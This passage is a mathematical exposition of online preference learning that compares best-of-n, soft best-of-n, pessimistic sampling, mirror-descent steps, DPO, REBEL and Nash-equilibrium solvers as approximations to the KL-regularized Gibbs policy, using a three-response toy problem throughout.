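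If C's reward is lowered from 1 to 0.6, the order of the rewards stays the same, so best-of-6 still returns (0.531, 0.410, 0.059). The Gibbs policy becomes (0.537, 0.397, 0.066), and the regret of best-of-6 falls from 0.035 to 0.0002. Best-of-6 is now an excellent oracle, whereas it was a poor one with the original reward, but the learner cannot distinguish the two problems from its output.

In the original toy problem, no fixed n gives sublinear regret. A learner that knew the rewards and used the best value, n = 7, would still lose 0.032 per round, or about 32,000 over a million rounds.

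Randomizing n can help. In this example, drawing six candidates 79% of the time and several hundred otherwise comes close to the Gibbs policy. But choosing those proportions requires knowing the Gibbs probabilities, and the method needs considerably more draws on average than exact rejection sampling with a known envelope.

### When best-of-n is nearly optimal

This seems to conflict with papers that call best-of-n nearly optimal. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, assume that a response consists of m tokens drawn independently from the same distribution, and that its reward is the sum of rewards for the tokens. They set n = e^(mδ) and compare best-of-n with the policy that has the highest expected reward among all policies within KL divergence mδ of the base policy. That policy is a Gibbs policy, with β chosen to use up the allowance. They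 prove that

KL(best-of-n‖Gibbs)/m → 0 as m grows.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends this to tokens that form a Markov chain, with rewards that depend on adjacent pairs, so the tokens need not be independent.

Both theorems divide the divergence by the response length m, so the total divergence could still grow with m, as long as it grows more slowly than m. Regret is β times the total divergence, so it could grow too. The number of candidates, n, grows exponentially with response length. At δ = 0.1 and 100 tokens, n is about 22,000.

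Balasundaram and Rameshwar also work out when the two policies coincide exactly for a single draw. Best-of-n multiplies the base density by n·u^(n−1), and the Gibbs policy multiplies it by exp(r/β)/Z. These are equal for every response only if

r = b + β(n − 1)·log u,

where b is the highest reward. In other words, the shortfall from the best reward must follow an exponential distribution with mean β(n − 1) under the base policy. Rewards between 0 and 1 never satisfy this exactly, because an exponential shortfall has no upper limit. With a finite set of d equally likely responses and rewards that follow the same formula, the divergence is about n/(8(n − 2)d²), or 0.000016 for n = 10 and d = 100.

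Best-of-n and the Gibbs policy often seem to agree approximately when there are many possible responses. Yang and colleagues generated base policies and rewards at random and compared the two under the same KL constraint. With more than 1,000 responses, the divergence between them stayed below 0.01 for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten responses, it stayed below 0.5. Because the rewards were random, the experiment gives little evidence about problems in which one rare response is much better than the rest.

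The toy problem shows the same pattern. Best-of-7 has KL divergence 0.562 and expected reward 0.295. The Gibbs policy with the same divergence has β ≈ 0.296 and expected reward 0.320, so best-of-7 gets 92% of the reward possible at that divergence. The regret of best-of-7 at β = 0.25 is 0.032, of which 0.025 is the difference in reward and 0.007 arises because a divergence of 0.562 is too small for that β. The papers on the trade-off allow β to vary with n, so their comparison excludes the 0.007, and they treat a gap of 0.025 as small. An online learner has a fixed β and incurs both amounts in every round.

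### Soft best-of-n

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) changes only the last step of best-of-n. Instead of always returning the candidate with the highest f, soft best-of-n returns candidate y with probability proportional to exp(f(y)/β), a method called sampling importance resampling in statistics. Replacing β with a temperature close to zero gives ordinary best-of-n. When the temperature is β, the output distribution converges to the Gibbs policy as n grows.

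| n | Soft best-of-n (A, B, C) | Regret, soft | Regret, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900, 0.090, 0.010 | 0.132 | 0.132 |
| 7 | 0.662, 0.279, 0.058 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| 30 | 0.516, 0.335, 0.149 | 0.009 | 0.114 |
| 100 | 0.457, 0.327, 0.216 | 0.001 | 0.156 |
| Limit | 0.426, 0.315, 0.259 | 0 | 0.338 |

At n = 7, soft best-of-n is worse than best-of-n. Seven candidates include C only 6.8% of the time, and soft selection then returns A too often. From n = 30 on, soft best-of-n is far better.

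Verdun and colleagues prove that

KL(π_f‖soft) ≤ log(1 + V/n),

where V is the variance of exp(f/β) under the base policy divided by Z². In the toy problem V ≈ 7.0. For rewards between 0 and 1, V is at most sinh²(1/(2β)), which is about 13 at β = 0.25 and about 5,500 at β = 0.1. They also bound the loss in expected reward. Relative to the Gibbs policy it is at most

M/(M + n), with M = e^(1/β)/Z − 1.

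Here M ≈ 24.9, which is C_cov − 1. The bound is 45% at n = 30 and 20% at n = 100, while the actual shortfalls are 24% and 9%.

For regret, the KL bound has its arguments in the wrong order, because regret depends on KL(soft‖π_f). A comparison of two procedures gives both directions. Soft best-of-n draws n base responses and marks one of them. The alternative procedure draws one response from π_f, marks it, and hides it at a random position among n − 1 base draws. Write Ẑ for the average of exp(f/β) over the n responses. Any given marked list is Z/Ẑ times as likely under soft best-of-n as under the alternative. Discarding the unmarked responses cannot increase the divergence, so

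KL(soft‖π_f) ≤ log Z − E[log Ẑ] ≤ Z·V/n,

where the average is over base draws and the last step uses the fact that Ẑ is at least 1 when rewards are nonnegative. Swapping the two procedures gives the bound of Verdun and colleagues. In the toy problem, the regret per round with a correct reward is therefore at most 3.7/n.

Both bounds are loose for large n. For bounded rewards, the total variation distance is of order 1/n and the KL divergence is of order 1/n². Ẑ fluctuates around Z by about 1/√n from one set of candidates to the next, but the output distribution averages over candidate sets, and the first-order fluctuations cancel. Verdun and colleagues' converse, which states that the total variation distance falls no faster than 1/√n and that the 1/n rate for KL cannot be improved, is therefore wrong for bounded rewards. For two equally likely responses with rewards 0 and 1, β = 1 and n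 = 100, their formula gives a KL divergence of 0.002, but the actual value is about 0.000008.

With the faster rate, n only has to grow like √t to keep the oracle error at 1/t in round t. In round one million of the toy problem, that takes about 7,500 draws, compared with at most about 13,700 for Foster and colleagues' SoftmaxSampler and an average of 26 for rejection sampling with a known envelope. Soft best-of-n can run without an envelope or a bound on C_cov, but the number of draws it needs for a given accuracy still depends on how far the Gibbs policy is from the base policy.

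### When the reward estimate is wrong

The scores so far have been the true rewards, but a learner has only an estimate of them, and best-of-n favors responses that the estimate overrates. Suppose the toy problem has a fourth response, D, with base probability 0.001, taken from A. Its true reward is 0, but the reward model scores it slightly above C. The reward model's mean squared error under the base policy is only about 0.001. Even so, the expected true reward of best-of-n peaks at about 0.77 near n = 170, then falls to 0.37 at n = 1,000 and approaches zero as n grows further, because a large enough sample almost always contains D.

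Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this effect for a fixed reward model with mean squared error ε² under the base policy. They measure plain expected reward, without a KL penalty, against a comparison policy π*. Their coverage measure is the average ratio C_avg = E_π*[π*(y)/π_ref(y)], which can be much smaller than the maximum. For the optimal policy in the original toy problem, the average is 8.0 and the maximum is 25.9. With rewards of at most 1, and omitting constants, best-of-n falls short of π* by at most

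C_avg·log(1/ε)/n + √(n·ε²).

The first term is the risk that no good response appears among the candidates. The second arises because best-of-n gives no response more than n times its base probability, so the mean squared error under its output is at most n·ε². The optimal n balances the two terms and leaves a shortfall of about (C_avg·ε²)^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors.

Huang and colleagues prove that the dependence on ε^(2/3) is unavoidable for best-of-n, whatever n is. No algorithm can guarantee a shortfall below ¼·√(C_avg·ε²), but some can match that rate. When ε falls by a factor of 1,000, the guarantee for best-of-n improves by a factor of 100, while the best possible guarantee improves by a factor of 1,000. Best-of-n can reach the better rate if the maximum ratio is small and n is roughly that ratio times log(1/ε).

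Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, whose optimal policy is

π(y) = π_ref(y)·max(0, (f(y) − λ)/b).

Here b is the strength of the penalty, and λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The algorithm estimates λ from n base draws and then uses rejection sampling. The weight on a response grows linearly with its score instead of exponentially. With b = 0.25 in the example with D, no response gets more than 4.8 times its base probability. D's probability is about 0.5%, compared with 2.5% under the Gibbs policy of the same scores at β = 0.25. The drawback is that this also limits good responses such as C, which gets only 4.8 times its base probability.

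With b of order ε/√C_avg, InferenceTimePessimism achieves the best possible rate with about √C_avg/ε draws. The guarantee also holds for every larger n, so drawing more samples does not weaken it. In experiments on grade-school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism did not show this decline. Because its weights are linear, the number of draws it needs grows only like 1/b, whereas exact sampling from a Gibbs policy can take e^(1/β) draws. But InferenceTimePessimism does not sample from a Gibbs policy, so a learner that used it as the oracle in greedy sampling would have a persistent oracle error.

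Whether best-of-n is near-optimal also depends on how success is measured. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) replaces expected reward with win rate and finds best-of-n optimal up to a logarithmic factor. This makes sense because win rate and best-of-n both depend only on which response ranks higher.

Smoothing offers another defence against errors in the scores. However many candidates soft best-of-n draws, D's probability in the example approaches 2.5%, not 100%. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) study this in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, again with regret in plain reward. With β as defined here and rewards of at most 1, their bound for soft best-of-n is

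√E_β·(√C₁ + √C₂) + √(2·log(1 + (C₁ − 1)/n)) + β·log C₂.

C₁ is one over the base probability of the response that the reward model scores highest, and C₂ is the same quantity for the truly best response. The error term is E_β = β·log E_ref[exp((f − r)²/β)], which lies between the mean squared error and the largest squared error. For ordinary best-of-n, the last term disappears, but E_β becomes the largest squared error. In the example with D, smoothing at β = 0.25 lowers the error term from 1 to 0.013.

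The bound is numerically loose, however. In that example it exceeds 4 even with unlimited draws, although regret can't exceed 1. A smaller upper bound also doesn't prove that the regret is smaller. Aminian and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a small experiment, in which they generated responses with a 1-billion-parameter model and used a language model as the judge of true quality. With a weak reward model, best-of-n performed worse at large n, and smoothing reduced the decline.

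### Two roles in the online loop

An online learner can use best-of-n to generate either response in a comparison. In the toy problem, if best-of-n with a fixed n generates y¹, regret grows linearly with the number of rounds even after the reward estimate has become accurate. The second response, y², does not count toward the regret, so using best-of-n for it affects regret only through how informative the labels are.

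A learner using best-of-n may learn very little about a response it underrates. Suppose its estimates are 0.1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. The Gibbs policy still returns C about once in 200 draws. Best-of-7 returns C only if all seven candidates are C, which has probability 10^(−14). If the learner sees numerical rewards only for its own draws, it will practically never discover its mistake. The greedy proof also fails, at the step that needs a bounded ratio between policies.

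The step remains valid for soft best-of-n at every n. With scores between 0 and 1, the ratio of its output probability to the base probability is at least n/(1 + (n − 1)·e^(1/β)). This bound is never below e^(−1/β), which is the lower bound for an exact Gibbs policy.

With comparisons, the learning guarantee holds if at least one of the two responses comes from a good sampler and the responses are independent given the prompt. If y² is a base draw, the guarantee holds with the factor e^(1/β), even if y¹ comes from best-of-n. If y¹ is an exact Gibbs draw and y² comes from best-of-n, the Gibbs draws are enough for the guarantee, but with the larger factor e^(2/β). Independence requires separate candidates for the two responses, so the learner cannot draw one pool and submit two of its members.

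| y¹, counted in the regret | y², not counted | Learning guarantee | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Gibbs policy | Base policy | Factor e^(1/β) | Logarithmic factors only |
| Exact Gibbs policy | Best-of-n | Factor e^(2/β) | Logarithmic factors only |
| Soft best-of-n, n growing like √t | Base policy | Factor e^(1/β) | Logarithmic factors only |
| Best-of-n, fixed n | Base policy | Factor e^(1/β) | Linear in general |
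| Best-of-n, fixed n | Best-of-n | None | Linear in general |

Xiong and colleagues and Ye and colleagues propose a different version for y², in which the best-of-n candidates come from the main agent instead of the base policy. With four candidates, the KL divergence from the main agent is then at most log 4 − 3/4 ≈ 0.64. This helps satisfy the constraint on their enhancer but does not replace the uncertainty search, so their sample guarantees do not carry over.

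Selecting by estimated reward can work against exploration. Suppose the learner in the toy problem estimates the rewards of A and B correctly but wrongly estimates C's as 0.4. Its main agent returns C with probability 0.031. The best of four draws from that agent is C with probability 0.023, and the best of eight with probability 0.005. A larger n makes the enhancer more likely to return B, whose reward the learner already estimates correctly, so raters are less likely to see C, whose estimate needs correcting.

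## A few gradient steps as a substitute

Rejection sampling and best-of-n choose among responses generated by the base policy. Training instead moves the policy itself toward the target, so later responses are drawn from the updated policy. PPO and DPO, the usual substitutes for the policy improvement oracle, both train with a limited number of gradient steps. The remaining distance to the Gibbs policy depends less on the number of steps than on what each step can compute.

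### The idealized step

Suppose first that the learner can list every response. Mirror descent improves the current policy π_k while staying close to it. One step solves

maximize E_π[f] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) − c·KL(π‖π_k),

where f is the reward estimate and c > 0 sets how strongly the step holds on to π_k. The argument that gave the Gibbs policy also gives the solution here:

π_(k+1)(y) ∝ π_k(y)^(1−γ) · π_ref(y)^γ · exp(γ·f(y)/β), with γ = β/(β + c).

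When every response has its own parameter, this is also the natural policy gradient step, which rescales the gradient by how much each parameter changes the policy.

If π_k is the Gibbs policy of the scaled reward s·f, substitution shows that π_(k+1) is the Gibbs policy of ((1−γ)s + γ)·f. The base policy has s = 0, so after k steps

s_k = 1 − (1−γ)^k.

Stopping early therefore leaves the policy only partly tilted. It is the exact Gibbs policy for a larger KL coefficient, β/s_k. The table shows the toy problem with the true rewards, β = 0.25 and γ = 1/2.

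| Steps | s | Equivalent KL coefficient | A | B | C | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Unbounded | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.132 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 | 0.057 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.598 | 0.268 | 0.134 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.29 | 0.515 | 0.296 | 0.189 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 0.27 | 0.471 | 0.307 | 0.222 | 0.001 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.25 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 0 |

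With γ = 1/2, each step near the end divides the regret by about four, because regret is quadratic in the missing part of the reward. For any reward between 0 and 1, the integral formula for regret bounds the oracle error after k steps by (1−γ)^(2k)/(8β²). With γ = 1/2 and β = 0.25, 4 steps are enough to bring the error below 1/t in round t = 100, and 11 steps are enough in round one million.

Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, prove a version that holds from any starting policy π_0 with positive probabilities:

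max_y |log π_k(y) − log π_opt(y)| ≤ 2·(1−γ)^k · max_y |log π_0(y) − log π_opt(y)|.

Linear convergence means that the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. The analysis uses an entropy penalty, which corresponds to a uniform base policy, but adding β·log π_ref to the reward turns the KL penalty into an entropy penalty. The analysis also proves linear convergence for problems with many successive decisions.

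Their second theorem allows the value that each step uses for a response to be off by up to δ. The policy then converges at the same rate until it reaches an error floor, which for one-shot decisions is 4δ/β in log-probability. At δ = 0.05 and β = 0.25, a response's probability could be wrong by a factor of about 2.2. The regret is much less sensitive to these errors. Unrolling the steps shows that the final policy is the Gibbs policy of a weighted average of the estimates used along the way, so after many steps its regret is at most δ²/(2β), or 0.005 for the same values.

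However, these step counts are a poor measure of computation. Cen and colleagues note that setting γ = 1 reaches the Gibbs policy in one step, but that step requires the same computation as the policy improvement oracle.

### What a real step has to leave out

For any γ, the step multiplies probabilities by exp(γf/β) and then normalizes over all responses. Avoiding this normalization by sampling still takes a lot of computation. With γ = 1/2, the steps in the toy problem raise the inverse KL coefficient from 0 to 2, 3, 3.5 and so on, like the stages of multi-step rejection sampling. Those stages reduce computation only if the learner trains a model at each one, and training is inexact.

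Ordinary gradient ascent on the regularized value avoids the normalizing constant, because the learner can estimate the gradient from the model's own responses. But the gradient for each response's parameter contains that response's probability as a factor. In the toy problem at the base policy, the gradients are −0.050 for A, 0.040 for B and 0.009 for C. A step of size 1 raises the log-odds of C against A by only 0.059, while the mirror step of the same size (γ = 0.25) raises them by 1. The ordinary gradient step also lowers the odds of C against B, a worse response, because B is nine times as common as C.

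The natural gradient removes this factor by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the policy is to each pair of parameters. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) point out in *REBEL* that this is impractical for modern generative models. PPO instead clips the update for responses whose probability has changed too much. Gao, Chang and colleagues object that clipping only zeroes the gradient on those samples, so it does not guarantee that the new policy stays near the old one.

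Sampling makes the problem with rare responses worse. A batch of 64 draws from the base policy contains no C about 53% of the time, and the estimated gradient then provides no signal to raise C's probability. The estimate is right on average, but only over many batches with no signal and a few with a large one. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the existing guarantee for entropy-regularized policy gradients weakens when the smallest action probability is not controlled, and that little is known about KL-regularized objectives with general parametric policies.

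The Gibbs policy may also lie outside a parametric policy class. *Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) proves that, under conditions on the features and on coverage, the natural gradient still converges linearly in that case, but only up to an approximation error that more steps do not reduce.

### Whole-response targets and token-level models

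This approximation error arises for language models even when the reward is simple. Foster and colleagues motivate linear softmax policies partly with the example of a language model in which only the last layer is trained. But that layer determines the probability of each next token, while their definition tilts the probability of the whole response. The two families of policies differ even for responses of two tokens.

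Let the first token be L or R, with equal probability under the base policy. After L, the second token gives the response a feature of 0 or 1, again with equal probability. After R, the feature is always 1/2. The whole-response policy with parameter θ weights each response by exp(θφ/β), where φ is the feature. Summing over the second token gives the odds of the first:

π_θ(L)/π_θ(R) = ½·(1 + e^(θ/β))/e^(θ/(2β)) = cosh(θ/(2β)).

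At β = 0.25 these odds are 3.76 for both θ = 1 and θ = −1, so the policy starts with L 79% of the time in either case. L is more likely because the second token can still lead to whichever end has the higher reward.

A token-level linear softmax policy multiplies the odds of L by exp(cθ/β), where c is the difference between the features of the two first tokens. Any c that favours L at θ = 1 favours R at θ = −1. With c = 0, the policy can get the second token exactly right but starts with L only half the time. Its regret is then 0.051 per round, no matter how long it trains.

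Conversely, a token-level policy is generally not a whole-response linear softmax policy, because it has a separate normalizing constant after each prefix and these constants are not linear in θ. A separate parameter for the first token would fix the example. But the number of prefixes grows exponentially with response length, and the correct adjustment to each depends on everything that could follow it. A large neural network may approximate these adjustments well, but the convergence theorems don't guarantee this.

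### What minimizing the DPO loss returns

DPO combines the reward fit and the policy improvement step in one loss. Under the conditions given for RSO, the exact minimizer of this loss with unlimited data is the Gibbs policy of the true reward. With finite data, a minimizer matches the observed comparisons, but the loss may leave the rest of the policy undetermined.

Suppose the toy learner has compared A with B 100 times, B has won 62 times, and no comparison includes C. The loss then depends only on the ratio of B's probability to A's, and is minimized when that ratio is 0.1 × (62/38)^4 ≈ 0.71. A policy with this ratio minimizes the loss whether it gives C a probability of 0.99 or zero. Which minimizer gradient descent reaches from the base policy depends on how the policy is parameterized. Here, it moves the parameters of A and B by equal amounts in opposite directions and leaves C's unchanged.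 C ends with probability 0.017, as if its reward were halfway between those of A and B. The Gibbs policy of a fitted reward depends just as much on what the reward class implies about C, but the choice of class is explicit.

The minimizer may also not exist. If C was preferred to A in their only comparison, an unrestricted policy can always reduce the loss by making A less likely relative to C. The regret proofs exclude this by bounding the rewards. Without such a bound, training relies on stopping early, and a few steps may then give a better policy than many.

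Optimization is fast when the problem has enough structure. For a fixed dataset, linear rewards and log-linear policies, *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* proves that the optimization error decays exponentially in the number of steps. This holds for gradient descent on the DPO loss and for a two-stage method that fits a reward and then runs a variant of natural gradient. The proof for DPO uses a condition that keeps the gradient from vanishing away from the minimum. The remaining statistical error depends on the dimension of the policy class for DPO and of the reward class for the two-stage method. Further optimization therefore gains little after a number of steps logarithmic in the sample size.

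If each round of repeated DPO uses the latest policy as its reference, the penalty for leaving the original base policy fades. *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (He, Yuan and Gu, 2024) shows that this procedure amounts to a proximal point method, which repeatedly optimizes the reward with a penalty for leaving the current policy. On the toy problem, two exact rounds at β = 0.25 give the Gibbs policy for β = 0.125, which is (0.025, 0.138, 0.837). Its regret at β = 0.25 is 0.199, more than the base policy's 0.132.

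He and colleagues measure plain reward, so the method is meant to produce this drift. After T rounds, their bound has an optimization error of order β/T and a statistical error that grows with T if the amount of data per round is fixed. Adding a momentum step, which extrapolates from the last two policies, multiplies the optimization error by 1 − α, where α is the momentum parameter, but divides the statistical error by the same factor. They assume that each round finds an exact minimizer of the loss, so the bound is in terms of rounds rather than gradient steps.

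### The choice of pairs in DPO

The number of gradient steps DPO needs depends on which pairs it compares. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse gradient descent on the DPO loss from the base policy, with a separate parameter for each of K responses. They measure the error on a pair as the difference between its true reward gap and the gap implied by the policy,

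r(y) − r(y′) − β·log[π(y)·π_ref(y′)/(π_ref(y)·π(y′))].

They prove that, with exact gradients, rewards between 0 and 1, and a learning rate of 1/(β²K), uniformly chosen pairs bring every such error below 0.588^T after T steps. They also construct a three-response problem in which uniform pairs converge no faster than linearly for any learning rate up to twice that value.

The obstacle is the shape of σ. A pair's contribution to the gradient is roughly its error times the slope of σ at its reward gap, and the slope is smaller for larger gaps. Pairs with different gaps therefore approach their targets at different speeds, and no single learning rate suits them all. The remedy is to sample each pair in proportion to the inverse of the slope at its gap z, which is

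1/σ′(z) = 2 + e^z + e^(−z).

A mixture of two samplers achieves this. One sampler draws both responses uniformly and contributes the constant 2. The other draws the first response with probability proportional to e^r and the second with probability proportional to e^(−r), which contributes the exponentials. The first-order errors then cancel in a single step, leaving only second-order terms.

The true reward is unknown, so the practical version of the mixture uses the reward implied by the current policy. Its error after T steps is at most 0.611^(2^T − 1), so the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each step (quadratic convergence). After five steps, the error is at most 0.07 for uniform pairs and 0.0000002 for the mixture. By the integral formula, if the largest error is D, regret is at most D²/(8β), so even the uniform sampler has regret below 0.003 at β = 0.25.

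Neither bound depends on K or β, but that is because each step uses an exact gradient, which requires the true preference probability of every pair of responses and so would take unlimited labels. Also, for a language model, a uniform draw over responses is a string of random tokens. Shi and colleagues also analyze noisy gradients. If the noise scale ν is below 1/576, about log(1/ν) steps bring the root mean square error below 14ν for the mixed samplers, with an extra rejection step in the practical version. They leave open whether uniform sampling has such a guarantee. An oracle error of 1/t needs ν of order 1/√t, so if the gradient is estimated by averaging independent samples, the batch must grow in proportion to t.

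For language models, the sampler replaces uniform draws with draws from the current policy and obtains the tilted distributions by combining the next-token scores of the current and base models. On a safety dataset, after three rounds and over three random seeds, it had a win rate of 80.7% against the reference model, compared with 78.3% for pairs drawn only from the current policy. On a second dataset, the rates were 84.4% and 83.5%, with standard deviations of 1.7 and 0.9 points. The same reward model labeled the training pairs and judged the results. The experiments suggest that the choice of pairs matters somewhat, but they do not test the convergence rates.

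### Regression on reward differences

REBEL, the algorithm of Gao and colleagues, turns a mirror step into a regression problem. It draws y from the current policy π_k and y′ from a second distribution μ, scores both with a reward function f, and minimizes the average of

( (1/a)·[log(π(y)/π_k(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_k(y′))] − [f(y) − f(y′)] )²,

where a is the learning rate. The normalizing constant cancels in the difference, as it does in DPO. If the regression is exact at every pair, the new policy is proportional to π_k·exp(a·f). Gao and colleagues also prove that a single step of the Gauss-Newton method, which replaces the policy's log-probabilities with a linear approximation, gives a natural gradient update.

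Regression makes better use of rare responses than an averaged gradient. A single appearance of C in the data determines its regression target relative to the response it is paired with, whereas C's contribution to the averaged gradient is proportional to how often it appears. With shared features, the learner may not need to see C at all. For example, if the log-probability ratios are linear in a single feature equal to the reward, one pair of A and B determines the parameter.

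The update needs one correction to serve as a policy improvement oracle, because it penalizes only distance from π_k and repeated steps therefore move past the Gibbs policy. With exact regressions and a = 1, the toy learner reaches the Gibbs policy after four steps, and after eight it has overshot to the same policy that two rounds of DPO with a moving reference produce. Replacing f by f − β·log(π_k/π_ref) in the regression restores the regularization toward the base policy and gives exactly the idealized step with γ = aβ. The learner can compute both log-probabilities for any response it has drawn.

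The main theorem in *REBEL* concerns plain reward. It assumes that each regression has mean squared error at most ε on its own distribution of pairs. The best of T policies then falls short of a comparison policy π* by at most order

√(1/T) + √(C·ε), where C = max π*(y|x)/μ(y|x).

If μ is the base policy and π* is the optimal policy, C is the coverage coefficient C_cov. This assumption is much weaker than accuracy at every response, but it introduces the factor C. In the toy problem, C_cov = 25.9 and ε = 0.001 make the second term 0.16. The average error can be this small even if the error on response C is about 0.3, because the base policy draws that response as y′ only about 1% of the time for any given partner.

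Gao and colleagues minimize the loss by gradient descent, with both responses drawn from the current policy. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarize forum posts, and GPT-4 preferred REBEL's summaries to human references 70.2% of the time, compared with 67.4% for PPO and 63.1% for iterative DPO. The KL divergence from the starting model was 29.0 for REBEL and 27.2 for PPO. Rejection sampling or best-of-n would need at least e^29, or about four trillion, draws from the starting model per response to move that far, so gradient training is not bound by the limit on those methods. The experiments did not measure the trained model's distance from the Gibbs policy, so they do not show whether it reached that policy. In a separate chat experiment with large batches, a second and third iteration generally did not help, which Gao and colleagues tentatively attribute to overfitting.

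### Steps toward an equilibrium

With general preferences, the oracle must find the equilibrium of a game, and repeating the exact best reply can move away from it. Smaller steps can cure this. In the earlier example, A always beats B, B beats C and C beats A, with a uniform base policy and β = 0.25. If the learner uses the mirror step with f(y) replaced by P(y,π_k), the probability that y beats the current policy, a linear approximation near the equilibrium multiplies the distance by

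√((1−γ)² + γ²/(12β²))

per step. The full best reply, γ = 1, gives 1.15 and diverges. Half a step, γ = 1/2, gives 0.76 and converges. At β = 0.1 the step must be smaller than about 0.21, and even the best choice removes only 5.5% of the distance each time.

Published solvers differ in whether the average of their policies converges or the last policy does. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the first kind as convergence of a mixture of the policies produced during training. To use this mixture, a trainer must keep the checkpoints and pick one at random for each response. Averaging the checkpoints' weights instead has no such guarantee. Guarantees for the last policy are therefore more useful.

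*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Nash-MD, the algorithm introduced in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, has a last iterate that converges at a polynomial rate. It also proves a high-probability guarantee for the last iterate of online IPO with parametric policies. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) achieves linear convergence of the last iterate without solving an inner optimization problem at each step. An extragradient method takes a trial step, evaluates the preferences there, and uses the result for the real step, so each update takes two steps. EGPO's analysis assumes a separate parameter for each response, so it does not address the normalization and representation problems.

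### A fixed number of steps per round

An online learner can start each round from the base policy or from the previous round's policy (a warm start). If it starts from the base policy and takes a fixed number of steps, it falls short of the full tilt in every round. With four half-steps per round from the base policy, the toy learner accumulates about 1,250 in regret over a million rounds, even with the correct reward.

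Most recent regret analyses do not cover this combination. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents an online version of VPO with regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, but the algorithm solves the policy problem in every round. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) uses one projected gradient step per round for the reward estimate. Each update takes constant time and needs no pass over old comparisons, which avoids the computation for the exact fit but not for the policy step. *Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual Bandits* (2026) takes one mirror step per round on the policy, but in a setting with finitely many actions, observed losses, and no penalty for leaving a base policy.

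For the KL-regularized problem, a bound on the idealized warm-started learner follows from the earlier calculations. Let the learner take k steps per round toward its latest estimate f̂_t, and write q = (1−γ)^k. Its policy in round t is then the Gibbs policy of

g_t = q·g_(t−1) + (1−q)·f̂_t, with g_0 = 0.

So g_t is a moving average of past reward estimates, and a mistake in an old estimate fades by a factor of q each round. Because g_t stays between 0 and 1, the bounds on the ratio to the base policy still hold. The regret in round t is at most

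(1/(2β))·e^(1/β)·Var_ref(g_t − r).

The variance of an average is at most the average of the variances, and across all later rounds the weights on any one estimate add up to at most 1. Summing therefore gives

Regret(T) ≤ (1/(2β))·e^(1/β)·[Σ_t Var_ref(f̂_t − r) + (q/(1−q))·Var_ref(r)].

The first term in the brackets is the same sum that bounds the learner with an exact oracle. If the second response in each comparison comes from the base policy, this sum grows only logarithmically, apart from the usual factor for the confidence level. The second term does not grow with T. For the toy problem with one half-step per round, it contributes at most 3.2 over the whole run. If the estimate is correct from the start, the actual contribution is 0.08, the sum of the regrets in the table from step 1 onward.

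In the idealized case, warm starts meet the 1/t error budget up to constants and logarithms, even with a single gradient step per round. They work because the target moves less and less as labels accumulate. The learner must keep π_ref as the reference in the penalty and use the previous round's policy only as the starting point. Using the previous policy as the reference too would bring back the drift of repeated DPO.

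Real training adds an error in every round. Suppose that each update misses its intended reward function by a mean squared error of ν under the base policy, ignoring any constant offset. The same averaging argument then allows an extra regret of order (1/β)·e^(1/β)·ν per round, so ν must fall like 1/t. Larger batches can reduce the sampling error, especially if y′ in the regression comes from the base policy, because responses that the current model has stopped producing can then reappear. If the policy class doesn't contain the target, some error remains however large the batches are. In the two-token example with c = 0, a warm-started learner still loses 0.051 in every round.

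## What exploration costs when samples are counted

The methods so far approximate the Gibbs policy of a reward estimate that the learner already has. An online learner must also improve that estimate by finding responses it knows little about and requesting their rewards. Foster and colleagues measure this search with two counts. T_data is the number of rewards the learner requests, and T_comp is the number of responses it draws from a sampling oracle. Both are counted until the learner can return a policy within ε of the optimal value with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner may discard a response without requesting its reward, so T_comp can be much larger than T_data. Every draw takes time, so T_comp is a lower bound on the running time.

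Two earlier algorithms each do well on only one of these measures. In each round, Online DPO minimizes the DPO loss on its data, draws two responses from the resulting policy and requests a label for them. T_comp therefore equals T_data, but in the worst case both are at least on the order of the smaller of C_cov and e^(1/β), because good responses appear only by chance. The bound on XPO's labels does not depend on coverage, but XPO must minimize a non-convex loss exactly.

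### The hidden response

Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the cost of coverage altogether. Their Theorem 2.1 concerns any algorithm that succeeds on every linear softmax problem with at most Y responses and with C_cov at most C*, where parameters, features and reward differences all have size at most 1. Even with the strong oracle, which samples from any policy in the class, such an algorithm must have either

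T_data ≥ Y/8, or T_comp ≥ c·min{exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C*},

where c is a constant and the proof takes ε = δ = 1/4. For a language model Y is astronomically large, which leaves only the bound on T_comp.

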